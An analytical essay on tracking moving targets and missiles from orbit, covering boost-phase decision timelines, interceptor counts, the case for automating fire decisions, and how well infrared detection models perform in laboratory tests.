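Radar separates moving targets from the ground using the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the target moves towards or away from the radar. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a truck approaching at 15 m a second shifts the echo by 1,000 hertz. A stationary radar could detect that easily, but a satellite moves at over 7 km a second, so the ground ahead of the beam's centre and the ground behind it produce different shifts. With a 5-metre antenna, the ground's echoes spread over about 3,000 hertz, and the truck's echo falls within that range. Engineers therefore place several receiving antennas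 along the satellite's path and compare what they record from the same spot at slightly different times, which cancels the echoes from still ground and leaves the truck's. A jet flying straight at the satellite at 250 m a second produces a shift of nearly 17,000 hertz, well outside the range of the ground's echoes, but one flying across the beam produces almost none.

At the Air & Space Forces Association's 2026 panel *Moving Target Indications from Space*, Dan Stewart of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, ranked targets by how hard they are to track. Ships are the easiest because they move slowly across open water. Vehicles are harder but mostly keep to roads. Aircraft are the hardest because they move fast in three dimensions against a cluttered background. Stewart called radar a key component but said the job requires several kinds of sensor and passing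 targets from one satellite to the next.

A missile track lasts minutes, but a missile launcher may need watching for hours or days, through dozens of satellite passes. When the launcher parks, its Doppler shift disappears, and another sensor has to confirm that the truck that later drives off is the same one. Launchers are also harder to identify than missiles, because almost everything on a road is harmless, whereas few things in the sky look like a rocket plume. This is why officials talk about automatic target recognition much more for ground vehicles than for missiles. Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon of the Space Force told the AFA panel that his service was developing such algorithms with industry because there would be so many tracks to work through.

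Stewart left open whether the processing would happen in orbit or on the ground, but gave a good reason for doing some of it on board. If the satellite can extract the useful information from an image, it has to send only that, which may be small enough to go straight to a handset in the field. The published plan for the aircraft-tracking programme leans towards ground processing. Space Systems Command's *Securing the Ultimate High Ground* describes "artificial intelligence (AI)-driven resilient ground processing" to filter clutter and find targets, but does not specify the type of sensor. According to the command's *Space Force accelerates SB-AMTI capabilities with multi-vendor awards*, later awards to three more companies are meant to develop several distinct capabilities, which may mean more than one kind of sensor.

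Defense News' *Space Force preps infrastructure operators for target tracking mission* (2025) described the technology for tracking aircraft from orbit as less mature than the technology for tracking ground targets. Both missions are meant to take over some of the work of radar aircraft that would not survive near China's coast in a war. Gagnon said the Air Force's old fleet of 16 JSTARS aircraft could watch two areas at a time, each about the size of West Virginia.

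The planned dates for tracking ground targets and aircraft from orbit are close together. A Space Force general said in August 2025 that the first ground-tracking satellites would launch within a year. A spokesperson later told Breaking Defense (2025) that those satellites were built mainly for other missions and that ones designed for ground tracking would not fly until 2028. Stewart said in February 2026 that the NRO would launch a demonstration later that year. For aircraft, Aviation Week's *Space Force Expects Demonstrable AMTI Capability In Two Years* reported in July 2026 that the service expected a first regional capability within two years and the full constellation by 2028. By September the Space Force had set up its first unit dedicated to tracking moving targets from orbit, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*.

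## Calculations of the time available for a decision

Onboard processing saves seconds, and their value depends on how long the target stays within reach. Physicists have calculated that time from publicly available data several times since 1990. They mostly assume that the defender's equipment works, so their results are upper limits.

### The American Physical Society's timeline

The fullest recent calculation is in the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), by a panel chaired by physicist Frederick Lamb. The panel modelled two North Korean ICBMs, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, to determine what it would take to hit them from orbit while their engines were burning.

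The defender does not see a missile as soon as it launches. The American Physical Society's first study of the problem, in 2003, estimated that cloud could hide a missile until it was about 7 km up, which takes 30 seconds for a solid-fuelled missile and 45 seconds for a slower liquid-fuelled one. The defender then needs another 15 or 20 seconds to estimate the missile's direction before it can aim an interceptor.

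The missile becomes fast enough to reach its target a few seconds before its engines stop, so the interceptor must hit it before then. The panel's latest times for a hit assume that the defender does not defend Alaska or the northern parts of the other states. Defending the northern cities makes the latest time 10 seconds earlier, and defending Alaska makes it 20 to 25 seconds earlier.

| | Hwasong-15 (liquid) | Hwasong-18 (solid) |
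|---|---|---|
| Engines burn for | 289 s | About 170 s |
| Satellites detect the missile | 45 s | 30 s |
| Earliest useful firing | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest useful hit | 285 s | 165 s |
| Left for a decision and the interceptor's flight | 220 s | 120 s |
| Interceptors in orbit to face ten missiles, no decision time | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| The same, with 30 s to decide | 5,500 | 36,000 |

The decision and the interceptor's flight must both fit within the same 220 or 120 seconds. Time spent deciding shortens the flight, so the interceptor has to start closer to the missile, and the defender needs more interceptors in orbit to ensure one is close enough. Averaged over the 30 seconds, each second of decision time requires 50 more interceptors against ten Hwasong-15s and about 670 more against ten Hwasong-18s.

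The panel counts as "decision time" everything that happens after the first estimate of the missile's path: checking whether the object is an ICBM, some other rocket or a decoy, refining the track, and making sure the defence is working. The 30-second figure is a round number for comparing designs, not a measurement of how long an officer needs, and software could use the full 30 seconds.

Time spent on a decision also means that interceptors on ships and drones must be closer to their targets. For an interceptor that reaches 5 km a second, 30 seconds of decision time shortens the distance from which it can hit by 120 to 135 km. Against the Hwasong-18, that leaves no safe place to station the interceptor.

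The panel acknowledges that machine learning and better sensors might lengthen the time available by estimating the missile's path sooner, but calls the improvement "as-yet-unquantified".

### Earlier and later estimates

In the first well-known calculation, published in 1990, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who supported Brilliant Pebbles, allowed interceptors about 600 seconds to reach a Soviet SS-18 before it had released all its warheads. Stein and colleagues recalculated the figure from the propellant and thrust of a space launcher built from the same missile and got less than 360 seconds. If detection and release take 30 seconds in both cases, each interceptor could cover about three times as much area under the 1990 figure.

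Most later work uses the timings from the 2003 study. *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (National Research Council, 2012) kept them, modelling a liquid-fuel missile that burns for 250 seconds and a solid-fuel missile that burns for 180 seconds. To protect Alaska and the western third of the United States from North Korea, an interceptor would have to hit the liquid-fuel missile at about 230 seconds or the solid-fuel missile at about 150 seconds. The report concluded that boost-phase defence was possible in principle but impractical for every mission its committee had been asked to consider.

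North Korea's liquid-fuelled missile has since turned out to burn longer than the model used in 2003, which gives the defender more time, but its new solid-fuelled missile hurts the defender far more than this helps. In a 2026 talk, *The "Golden Dome"*, Lamb said that a missile from the nearest Russian base could strike Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds.

Stein and colleagues express the defender's delay as a single "release time", measured from the missile's launch until the interceptor fires, and try three values. The longest, 45 seconds, matches the 2003 figure for solid-fuelled missiles. Canavan argued in 2003 that better satellites would allow the middle value, 30 seconds. The shortest, 15 seconds, assumes a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated command system.

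They infer from their own modelling that CBO used a release time of around 15 seconds to arrive at 7,800 interceptors, though CBO does not state the release time. If they are right, the best-known estimate of the orbital layer's cost allows no time for a person to approve a shot. It also assumes detection in half the time that the American Physical Society panel allows for a solid-fuelled missile to climb into view. Faster software cannot make detection that early, because it has nothing to process until the missile clears the cloud.

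### The absentee ratio

The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors a defender must keep in orbit for each one within reach of a launch. CBO's figures give 390. Stein and colleagues' results follow from a short formula:

absentee ratio = A / π(vw + r)²

A is the area of the band of Earth the orbits cover, v is the interceptor's speed, w is the window (the missile's burn time minus the release time), and r is the radius of the missiles' launch area. The denominator is the area of the circle that one interceptor can defend.

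Missiles launched from China's silo field at Hami probably burn for about 190 seconds, so a release time of 30 seconds leaves an interceptor 160 seconds to reach them. At 4 km a second it covers 640 km in that time. Adding the field's own radius of 25 km gives a circle with an area of 1.39 million square km. The band between 42.45 degrees north and south has an area of about 345 million square km, so the absentee ratio, the number of interceptors in orbit for each one within range, is 248. Hami has 110 silos, so having one interceptor within range for each silo requires about 27,300 in orbit.

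Because reach is squared, lost seconds matter most when the window is short. Each second of delay raises the total by a fraction of about 2/w, which is 1.25% for a window of 160 seconds and nearly 3% for one of 70. Stein and colleagues' totals for a 4 km/s interceptor show the effect:

| Missiles | Time allowed for a hit | 15 s release | 30 s release | 45 s release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 Russian Sarmats | 345 s | 2,420 | 2,646 | 2,906 |
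| 110 Chinese missiles at Hami | 190 s | 22,985 | 27,319 | 33,007 |
| 4 North Korean missiles with a hypothetical fast burn | 100 s | 3,830 | 5,646 | 9,141 |

Increasing the decision time from 15 to 45 seconds adds 20% to the first total, 44% to the second and 139% to the third. The Sarmat figures look low only because they include hits up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when the missile may have already released most of its warheads.

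The formula also overstates the interceptors' reach because it assumes they hit full speed instantly. The American Physical Society panel assumes an average acceleration of ten times gravity. At that rate, an interceptor takes 41 seconds to reach 4 km a second, which reduces its reach by about 80 km. Against the fast-burning missile with a 30-second release, reach falls from 280 km to about 200 km, which doubles the number of interceptors needed.

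An attacker can exploit the ratio by launching all its missiles at once. The panel calculates that fresh interceptors move into position in about 200 seconds, so a defender could deal with missiles launched at longer intervals one at a time.

### From sensor to order

No public document gives the full sequence of delays for the Tracking Layer or Golden Dome. Estimates of the largest delays come from the physics studies, and some of the others can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

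A satellite's distance from Earth adds almost no delay. Light takes about 0.12 seconds to reach geosynchronous orbit and 0.003 seconds to reach a satellite 1,000 km overhead, so moving a sensor from the higher orbit to the lower one saves about a tenth of a second.

| Step | Time | What onboard processing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missile climbs above cloud | 30–45 s | Nothing |
| Software confirms the missile and estimates its heading | 15–20 s | May shorten it |
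| Signal crosses between orbit and ground | 0.003–0.12 s | Nothing |
| Satellite waits for a link | None with a relay or station in view, otherwise minutes to hours | Nothing, though a short message can use more kinds of link |
| Link carries the data | 0.64 s for a raw image at 100 megabits a second, under 0.001 s for a track | Removes nearly all of it |
| Ground system queues and fuses tracks | Not public | Removes it only if fusion moves into orbit |
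| Software assigns interceptors | Not public | Nothing, unless this also moves into orbit |
| A person decides | 0 or 30 s in the American Physical Society's designs | Nothing |
| Order reaches the interceptor | A fraction of a second if a link is open | Nothing |

The raw image in the table is the 8-megabyte frame from the earlier 4-million-pixel sensor example. One satellite sending a frame every second needs 64 megabits a second. Two would overload a shared link of 100 megabits a second, and the queue would grow for as long as both kept sending. Sending short track messages instead prevents this queue, and this is probably the most dependable saving from onboard processing.

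A satellite in low orbit with no ground station in view may be unable to send its data to the ground for longer than the missile's entire flight, however quickly its processor works. Relay satellites solve this problem, and they are useful with or without AI.

The 15 to 20 seconds for estimating the heading are hard to shorten because a missile is still going nearly straight up soon after launch, and its path gives little indication of where it will go. The National Research Council committee found it counterproductive to commit an interceptor any earlier, even if a sensor detected the launch immediately. If the early estimate is badly wrong, the interceptor will be too far off course to reach the missile.

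If better processing nevertheless cut this step from 15 seconds to 5 for the Hwasong-18, the defender could manage with about a sixth fewer interceptors, allowing for the interceptor's acceleration. Or it could keep all 16,000 and give a person ten more seconds to decide. The choice between these is a matter of policy and money.

### Missions with more time

Midcourse defence allows more time for a decision. An ICBM from Iran would take about 40 minutes to reach the United States. The National Research Council committee allowed about one minute to detect and characterise the launch and 15 to 17 minutes for the interceptor's flight. That leaves more than 20 minutes, but the committee expected only a few minutes for requesting permission, making the decision and passing on the order. Other missiles have shorter flights, and a defender who waits until the last moment loses the chance of a second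 shot.

Even so, a few minutes is enough for a person to look at the evidence and ask a question. Saving ten seconds by processing data on board changes little at this stage, because the commander's main difficulty is knowing which object is the warhead, and receiving the message sooner does not resolve it.

Missile warning allows even more time, because no weapon has to reach the missile. After the first minute, nearly all of the flight time remains to check the report against other sensors and act on it.

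Ships and launchers are different because they move along the surface. One minute after being seen, a truck traveling at 15 m a second, about the speed of a fast warship, can be anywhere within 900 m of where it was, a search area of 2.5 square km. After ten minutes the search area is about 250 square km. A satellite that has to wait for a ground station before sending its images could therefore deliver a position too old to use. In this case, onboard processing may save minutes instead of seconds.

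Human judgement also takes little time compared with a missile's flight. A cruise missile flying at 250 m a second takes 33 minutes to cover 500 km, so an officer who thinks for 30 seconds adds 1.5% to the delay. Sensors have to keep tracking the target during the flight anyway. Those 30 seconds matter more when a launcher is about to fire, because there may be only minutes to find it, decide and strike.

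### Assigning interceptors to missiles

The usual measure of a plan for assigning interceptors is its expected leakage, the average number of missiles that get through:

L = Σⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor i destroys missile j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan sends that interceptor to that missile and 0 if not. For each missile, the formula multiplies the chances that the interceptors sent to it miss, then adds up the results for all the missiles. A planner who cares more about some targets than others can give each missile a weight.

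The best assignment of interceptors to missiles may not include the single shot most likely to succeed. Suppose interceptor A has an 80% chance of stopping the first missile and a 60% chance of stopping the second, while interceptor B, which is badly placed, has chances of 70% and 20%. Assigning A to the first missile uses the best single shot but leaves B for the second, so the expected number of missiles that get through is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. Swapping the assignments gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and sending both interceptors after the first missile gives 1.06.

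A person can check four ways of assigning interceptors to missiles, but 20 interceptors can be assigned to ten missiles in 10²⁰ ways. Software should therefore make the assignments, regardless of who should hold authority. An officer can still approve or refuse the plan as a whole.

The formula assumes that misses are independent. Two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of hitting, leave a 9% chance that the missile survives. If both steer by the same fused track and the track is wrong, both miss. In the extreme case where every failure has a shared cause, the missile's chance of survival stays at 30% even with a second interceptor. The quality of the tracks therefore limits how much extra interceptors can reduce that chance.

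Even if misses are independent, two such shots at each of ten missiles would stop all ten only 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰). The defender must also keep some interceptors in reserve. Stein and colleagues describe an attacker who launches missiles from silos first, waits for the defender to use up the interceptors overhead, and then fires mobile missiles through the gap this leaves.

### The speed argument

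The case for letting machines fire has three steps. The window is short. People cannot judge each shot within it. So machines must.

The first step holds for boost-phase defence but not for most other missions. Even for boost phase it is incomplete, because the enemy helps to set the length of the window. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a solid-fuelled missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were about 5% heavier. A report to a US government panel in the 1980s reportedly put the minimum burn time at 60 seconds, with a loss of less than a fifth of the payload. A 60-second burn leaves 15 seconds after the 45-second release time. An interceptor travelling at 4 km a second would cover 60 km in that time, and less once its acceleration is counted. An opponent willing to redesign its missiles can therefore cancel the seconds that the defender gains from automation.

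The second step is well supported for boost-phase defence. The National Research Council committee wrote that a computer program would largely make the decision to fire, while people confirmed that the system seemed to be working. But this step attributes the shortage of time to human limits, when part of the problem is a lack of information. Lamb estimates that a defender would usually need 30 seconds or more, after the first possible shot, to establish that a rocket is an ICBM on an attacking path. A machine would face the same delay, so a program that fires at 45 seconds has less evidence than a person would have at 75 seconds. For example, the Dnepr, a Russian space launcher, used the first two stages of the SS-18 missile and flew from the same silos, so no software could have distinguished it from the missile by its plume alone.

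An enemy could also exploit a defence that fires early. Stein and colleagues suggest that China could regularly launch cheap research rockets whose plumes resemble that of a DF-31's first stage, so that an automatic defence wastes interceptors on them.

*Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* (Priedhorsky and Wells, 2026) simulates interceptors that launch as soon as sensors identify a threat and correct their course as the track improves. In principle, a commander could launch first and call off the hit later, though each false alarm would use up an interceptor. This approach conflicts with the National Research Council committee's finding that earlier launches are counterproductive, probably because the simulated interceptors have motors that can vary their thrust over a wide range. It also depends on reliable early detection, which Priedhorsky and Wells leave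 for later work.

People can decide before the launch instead of during it, by granting authority in advance (pre-delegation), so the conclusion that machines must decide does not follow directly from the first two steps. The National Research Council committee expected civilian leaders to exercise control by setting the rules that the program follows. This is a real form of control, but it is limited in boost phase, where an officer who holds authority in advance still has only seconds to use it. In practice, the authority then passes to the software. Advance authority is most useful in midcourse defence, where it saves the minutes needed to reach a senior leader and leaves the officer on duty time to think. For boost phase, a more limited version would have a commander switch on automatic firing for a particular region during a crisis, based on a judgement of the situation rather than of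 each rocket.

Another reply is that later layers of defence allow more time, so a person can let a doubtful target pass. This depends on how well those layers work. The American Physical Society panel expects existing US defences against ICBMs to remain weak for 15 years, mainly because of decoys, and warns that debris from a boost-phase hit could make midcourse intercept harder. Sherman (2025), in *Griffin*, reports that Mike Griffin, a former Pentagon technology chief, sees midcourse intercept as the "low-hanging fruit" of defence from orbit. An orbital weapon used in midcourse would have more time to act, which would remove much of the pressure to automate the decision, but it would still face decoys.

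The last reply is that boost-phase defence may not be worth building, in which case there would be no need to automate it. The American Physical Society panel estimated that each $20 million missile North Korea added would force the defender to spend about a thousand times as much. General Guetlein has also become cautious, telling lawmakers that without affordable boost-phase interceptors "we will not go into production" (Defense One, 2026).

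Supporters can answer that launch prices have fallen by a factor of 20 and that mass production could lower interceptor prices by as much. The panel accepts that such savings could cut costs tenfold or more, but doubts that military buyers would achieve them. Cheaper interceptors would also make it more affordable to field the extra ones needed to give a person time to decide. Against ten Hwasong-15s, allowing 30 seconds requires 1,500 interceptors on top of 4,000, and a defender who can afford the first 4,000 could plausibly buy the rest. Against ten Hwasong-18s, it requires 20,000 more, which makes it much harder for the defender to avoid choosing between automatic fire and no boost-phase defence.

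## Laboratory tests of detection and prediction models

Extra time for a decision helps only if the software has found the right object. Most public evidence on whether learned models can do this comes from university laboratories, which test them on collections of infrared images. In *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection*, Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues (2026) count 320 papers in this field in 2026, up from 34 in 2022, and say that at least 70% of publications come from Chinese laboratories.

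### The test images

Bouwmans and colleagues describe 32 public datasets. These six show the range:

| Dataset | Real images | Simulated images | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA-SIRST | 427 | None | Various dim objects |
| IRSTD-1K | 1,000 | None | Drones, people, vehicles, boats |
| MWIRSTD | 1,053 | None | Rockets, debris, vehicles |
| NUDT-SIRST | None | 1,327 | Ships, planes, drones |
| IRDST | 40,650 | 102,077 | Aircraft |
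| IRSatVideo-LEO | None | 91,021 | Aircraft and missiles, seen from low orbit |

"Simulated" usually means that researchers added artificial targets to real backgrounds. IRSatVideo-LEO, the closest of the six to missile tracking, combines real satellite images with simulated satellite motion, target paths and target brightness. MWIRSTD is the only dataset of real images that the survey describes as showing rockets, and its images come from 14 videos. IRDST's 40,650 real frames come from 85 scenes. Neighbouring frames of a video look much alike, so these totals overstate how varied the images are.

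In simulated images, researchers know exactly which pixels belong to the target, whereas hand-made labels for real images contain mistakes, including many in NUAA-SIRST, according to the survey. But a model trained on simulated images can learn the simulator's quirks. One early dataset of about 10,000 images used artificial blobs as targets, with labels larger than the blobs, and later researchers advised against relying on it.

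### What the scores measure

Papers usually report three scores. Detection probability is the share of real targets that the model finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of all pixels that the model wrongly marks as a target, in parts per million. Overlap, or "intersection over union", is the number of pixels in both the marked area and the true target, divided by the number in either. If a target covers six pixels and the model marks six, four of them correctly, the overlap is 4/8, or 50%. A tracker could still use that detection because it mainly needs the target's centre, so overlap matters less for missile tracking than for laboratory rankings.

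Plain accuracy would be useless as a score. Targets cover less than 0.1% of a typical image, so a model that never reports a target still classifies more than 99.9% of the pixels correctly.

The false-alarm rate is hard to convert into a number of alerts, because ten false pixels could be one blob or ten separate alerts.

The scores also depend on how hard the images are. Researchers usually measure difficulty by the signal-to-clutter ratio, which is the target's brightness minus the average brightness of the background around it, divided by the standard deviation of that background's brightness. Bouwmans and colleagues consider the field too reliant on this one number.

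### Results on familiar images

The leading models do very well on images like those they trained on. *Na-IRSTD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that found every target in the simulated NUDT-SIRST test images and 95.4% of those in the real images of IRSTD-1K. The model divides each image into 64 patches, scores each for the likely presence of a target, and examines the five highest-scoring patches at full resolution. Designers cannot simply shrink images to save computing power on a satellite, because shrinking can erase a target only a few pixels wide. When Xu and colleagues halved the resolution of IRSTD-1K, detection fell from 93.1% to 89.8% and false alarms rose by nearly two-thirds.

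Recent progress on the real images has been mostly in false alarms. A 2022 model called ISNet already found 95.6% of the targets in IRSTD-1K, slightly more than the 2026 model, but it wrongly marked 15.4 pixels per million against 4.3. (Xu and colleagues define the rate as false detections per image, but one false detection in their 200 test images would already be 5,000 per million, so the published figures are presumably per pixel.)

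Small differences between models mean little because the test sets are small. *LCPNet* (2026) uses test sets of 86 and 201 images. If each of the 86 images held one target, a single miss would lower the detection probability by more than a percentage point. Even a model that found all 86 targets could have a true miss rate of 3%.

Video from low orbit is a more relevant test. *FeedbackSTS-Det* (2026) presents a network that examines about ten frames together, and reports that it found 95.3% of the targets in IRSatVideo-LEO with 0.55 false pixels per million. The best classical method in the comparison found 78.2%, with 1.81 false pixels per million. Using several frames helped a great deal, since no single-frame model found more than 73%. These results are good evidence that learned models can outperform general-purpose classical methods on this kind of video. However, the comparison includes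 nothing like the specialised processing that Pfeiffer and colleagues patented, which uses the satellite's known motion to recognise clutter, so it does not show whether learned models would outperform that processing.

The network would also be hard to use on a satellite. It processed about eight images of 256 × 256 pixels per second on the researchers' hardware. A frame from the 4-million-pixel sensor in the earlier examples has as many pixels as 61 such images, so it would take about seven seconds to process. The network also uses later frames to correct its detections in earlier ones, so a live system would have to wait for those frames.

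### Results on unfamiliar images

A fairer test uses images from a dataset that the model has never seen. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *HyTBE*, trained eleven models on two datasets and tested them on a third, then repeated this so that each of the three datasets served once as the test. The table compares their own model, the best of the eleven by overlap, with the results on familiar images:

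| Test images | Training images | Targets found | False pixels per million | Overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT-SIRST (simulated) | Same dataset | 100% | 1.2 | 97% | Xu and colleagues |
| NUDT-SIRST (simulated) | Two other datasets | 87% | 52 | 65% | Li and colleagues |
| IRSTD-1K (real) | Same dataset | 95% | 4.3 | 73% | Xu and colleagues |
| IRSTD-1K (real) | Two other datasets | 87% | 96 | 52% | Li and colleagues |
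| NUAA-SIRST (real) | Two other datasets | 99.6% | 13 | 79% | Li and colleagues |

The results on familiar and unfamiliar images came from different models, but the same pattern appears with a single model. DNANet, a widely used network, found 95% of the targets in IRSTD-1K after training on that dataset and 79% after training on two others. The comparison is rough because the two research groups divided and prepared the images differently. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, also warn that performance can fall severely on unfamiliar images.

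The size of the drop is hard to predict from results on one dataset. Of the eleven models, DRPCANet had the lowest false-alarm rate on NUAA-SIRST, at 7.9 per million, but the highest on IRSTD-1K, at 369 per million.

Detection is also weaker for very small targets. Xu and colleagues assembled 294 test images in which every target is smaller than 20 pixels, with a median of six. Their model, trained only on simulated images, found 82% of these targets and wrongly marked 34 pixels per million as targets. Because both the target size and the datasets changed, it is unclear from this test how much each contributed to the decline.

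Training on more varied images improves detection. Li and colleagues altered the brightness, shape and size of targets, and separately the contrast and noise of backgrounds, so that the training set included combinations missing from the original images. In the NUAA-SIRST test, this raised a basic model's overlap from 69% to 72%, and their other changes raised it to 79%.

### Predicting a glider's path

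After detecting a glider, the defender needs to predict its path. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (Baradaran, 2025) combines three kinds of neural network to do this. A convolutional network extracts short patterns from a sequence of positions, and two networks with a form of memory (LSTM and GRU) extract longer ones. Three copies of the combined model each predict the next value of one coordinate.

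The data apparently come from a single simulated flight. The missile starts at a height of 80 km and a speed of 5,100 m/s, and the simulation calculates its position every 0.1 seconds for 300 seconds. Baradaran used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The average error was 3,110 (presumably metres), or 1.83%.

The percentage is a poor measure of accuracy because it depends on the arbitrary point from which the simulation measures distance. An error of 3 km is large for a missile that moves only about 500 m between one position and the next. If the model predicts one step ahead, as the paper describes, assuming the missile had not moved would give a smaller error, and assuming constant speed and direction would usually be wrong by only a few metres. Baradaran does not compare the model with either of these rules or with a Kalman filter, so the study gives no reason to prefer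 the neural network.

The simulated flight also leaves out most of what makes a glider hard to track. The published equations let the missile climb and descend but not turn left or right. They also ignore the curvature of the Earth, which at that speed offsets about 40% of gravity. The model receives exact positions instead of the noisy, intermittent direction measurements a satellite supplies, and the simulation includes no maneuvers to evade a defender.

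Baradaran describes two better studies. One simulated several kinds of manoeuvre and tested its predictions on three types of glider. In the other, vehicles were identified more accurately the longer they were observed, which supports the earlier point that firing sooner means firing on weaker evidence. A convincing test would use gliders and manoeuvres absent from the training data, add realistic sensor errors, and compare the model's predictions 10, 30 and 60 seconds ahead with those of a well-tuned filter.

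### Aircraft detection on a nanosatellite

In *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference*, Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) designed a detector for a satellite about the size of a shoebox, to find aircraft in ordinary daylight images with a resolution of about 1.5 m per pixel. The chip they chose uses 2 watts and has 8 megabytes of fast memory, so they picked a small network and converted its numbers to 8-bit integers, which shrank it to about 2.5 megabytes.

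The researchers' training images contained 17,814 military aircraft but only 4,457 helicopters. To correct the imbalance, they adapted the image generator FLUX to the real helicopter images and generated about 2,200 more, with backgrounds such as forests, coasts and deserts. An earlier version of the detector labelled these images automatically, so any aircraft it missed or misplaced became an error in the training data.

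The generated images improved the detection of helicopters, for which the F1 score, which combines the share of targets found with the share of detections that are correct, rose from 0.68 to 0.81. They had little effect on the detector's overall performance. Flipping, cropping and recolouring existing images had already raised average precision, a score that covers all confidence thresholds, from 77.9% to 81.6%, and the generated helicopters raised it only to 82.2%. The best overall F1 score rose from 0.78 at the start to 0.79 at the end.

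The source of some test results is also unclear. The reported counts include 7,931 correctly identified civil aircraft, but the original training set contained only 8,603, and it was nearly four times the size of the validation and test sets combined.

The detector has not run on the satellite's chip. Delgado-Rosa and colleagues estimated its speed, 25 to 30 images a second, from tests on a larger processor. They list hardware and radiation tests as future work, and acknowledge that the model may have learned features found only in the generated images.

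The same method would be riskier for missiles. An image generator trained on images of real helicopters can place helicopters in new surroundings, but for an enemy missile that nobody has recorded, it could only reproduce its designers' guesses about what the missile looks like.

### From the laboratory to a war

Armed forces have better data than universities. American warning satellites have recorded launches for decades, and developers with access to those recordings can train models on real missile plumes. But most of the recordings were made from high orbit with different sensors and show test launches and regional wars rather than an attack on the United States. They may not include new missiles at all.

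Public benchmarks resemble the task even less. One includes drones and birds filmed from 100 to 800 metres away, whereas a tracking satellite may be 2,000 km from its target. A war would add backgrounds that are rare in any dataset, such as burning cities, large explosions and debris from earlier intercepts.

The most important limitation of benchmarks like these is that they do not test resistance to deliberate deception, so a high score is no evidence of it. A detection probability of 95% is an average over a fixed set of images. It is a poor guide to performance against an enemy who learns where a model performs badly and tries to create those conditions. Researchers have known for more than a decade that deliberately deceptive inputs can defeat image-recognition models that score well on ordinary tests. Defences against known forms of deception have often failed against new ones.

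### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Detection models usually attach a confidence score to each detection. A model is calibrated if these scores match reality, so that about 90% of detections with a confidence of 90% are real. To measure this, researchers sort the detections into bands of similar confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the share that proved correct:

calibration error = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |aᵦ − cᵦ|

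Here N is the total number of detections, nᵦ the number in a band, aᵦ the share of them that are real, and cᵦ their average confidence. If a model gives 1,000 detections a confidence of 90% and only 600 are real, its error for that band is 30 percentage points.

Raw confidence scores are a poor substitute for calibrated ones. In the nanosatellite study, the best confidence threshold was 0.78 for the first version of the detector, 0.26 for the second and 0.39 for the third, although all three used the same network design. An operator would have had to relearn what a score of 0.5 meant after each update. Bouwmans and colleagues list more than 20 conventional measures, none of which checks calibration.

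Calibration also depends on how common targets are. Suppose half the candidates in a laboratory test are real, and a calibrated model gives one of them a confidence of 90%. The evidence favours a real target by nine to one. If only one candidate in 1,000 is real, the same evidence implies a 0.9% probability that the target is real (9 / (9 + 999)).

Researchers also test whether a model can detect inputs unlike anything in its training data. One method treats low confidence as a warning, but models can be wrong with high confidence. Another measures how far the input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation. A third trains several models separately and checks whether their outputs differ. To test these methods, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and calculate how often a method ranks an unfamiliar input as stranger than a familiar one, which would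 happen 50% of the time by chance.

Such a test covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input that the researchers thought to include. It also does not show what the satellite should do with an unfamiliar object. Discarding the object would be dangerous, since a new type of missile should also look unfamiliar. It is safer to keep tracking it and tell a person that the identification is unreliable, but boost-phase defence may not leave enough time for this.

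### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces many false alerts when launches are rare. Suppose satellites record 1,000,000 heat events, of which 1,000 are launches. A detector that catches 99% of the launches and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other events would produce 990 true alerts and 999 false ones, so an alert is about as likely to be false as true.

The general rule is:

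share of alerts that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of events that are launches, d is the detection probability, and f is the share of other events that the detector flags. If only 10 of the million events were launches, the same detector would give about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, and only 1% of its alerts would be real. The meaning of an alert therefore changes between peace and war even if the software does not. Image benchmarks cannot supply this figure, because they count false pixels instead of false events and most of their images contain a target.

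A second sensor can remove most false alerts. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, their errors are independent, and the system reports a launch only if both sensors detect one. The second sensor would confirm 99% of the 990 true alerts but only 0.1% of the 999 false ones, leaving about 980 true alerts and one false one. However, the system would miss 20 launches instead of 10. If it reported a launch whenever either sensor detected one, it would miss almost none but give nearly 2,000 false alerts.

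The improvement depends on the errors being independent. The next table assumes that some of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that always fools the second sensor too:

| False alarms with a shared cause | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 980 | 11 | 98.9% |
| 20% | 980 | 201 | 83% |
| All | 980 | 999 | 50% |

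Some causes of false alarms are less likely than others to affect two satellites at once. Sunlight glinting off a cloud, which contributed to a Soviet false alarm in 1983, is strongest in one direction, so a satellite at another angle may not see it. A large fire gives off heat in every direction, so both satellites could detect it. Two satellites running the same model will also tend to make the same mistakes. The Tracking Layer's contractors each write their own clutter-suppression software, which should give some protection against this.

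Adding a different kind of sensor can therefore be more useful than adding a second copy of a good one. Suppose a radar confirms only 95% of real launches and wrongly confirms 1% of other events, ten times the infrared sensor's rate. If its errors are independent of the infrared sensor's, combining the two leaves about 940 true alerts and 10 false ones. A second infrared sensor that shared 20% of the first one's false alarms would leave 201 false alerts, though it would also catch 40 more launches.

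## Radiation tests and the reliability of processors in orbit

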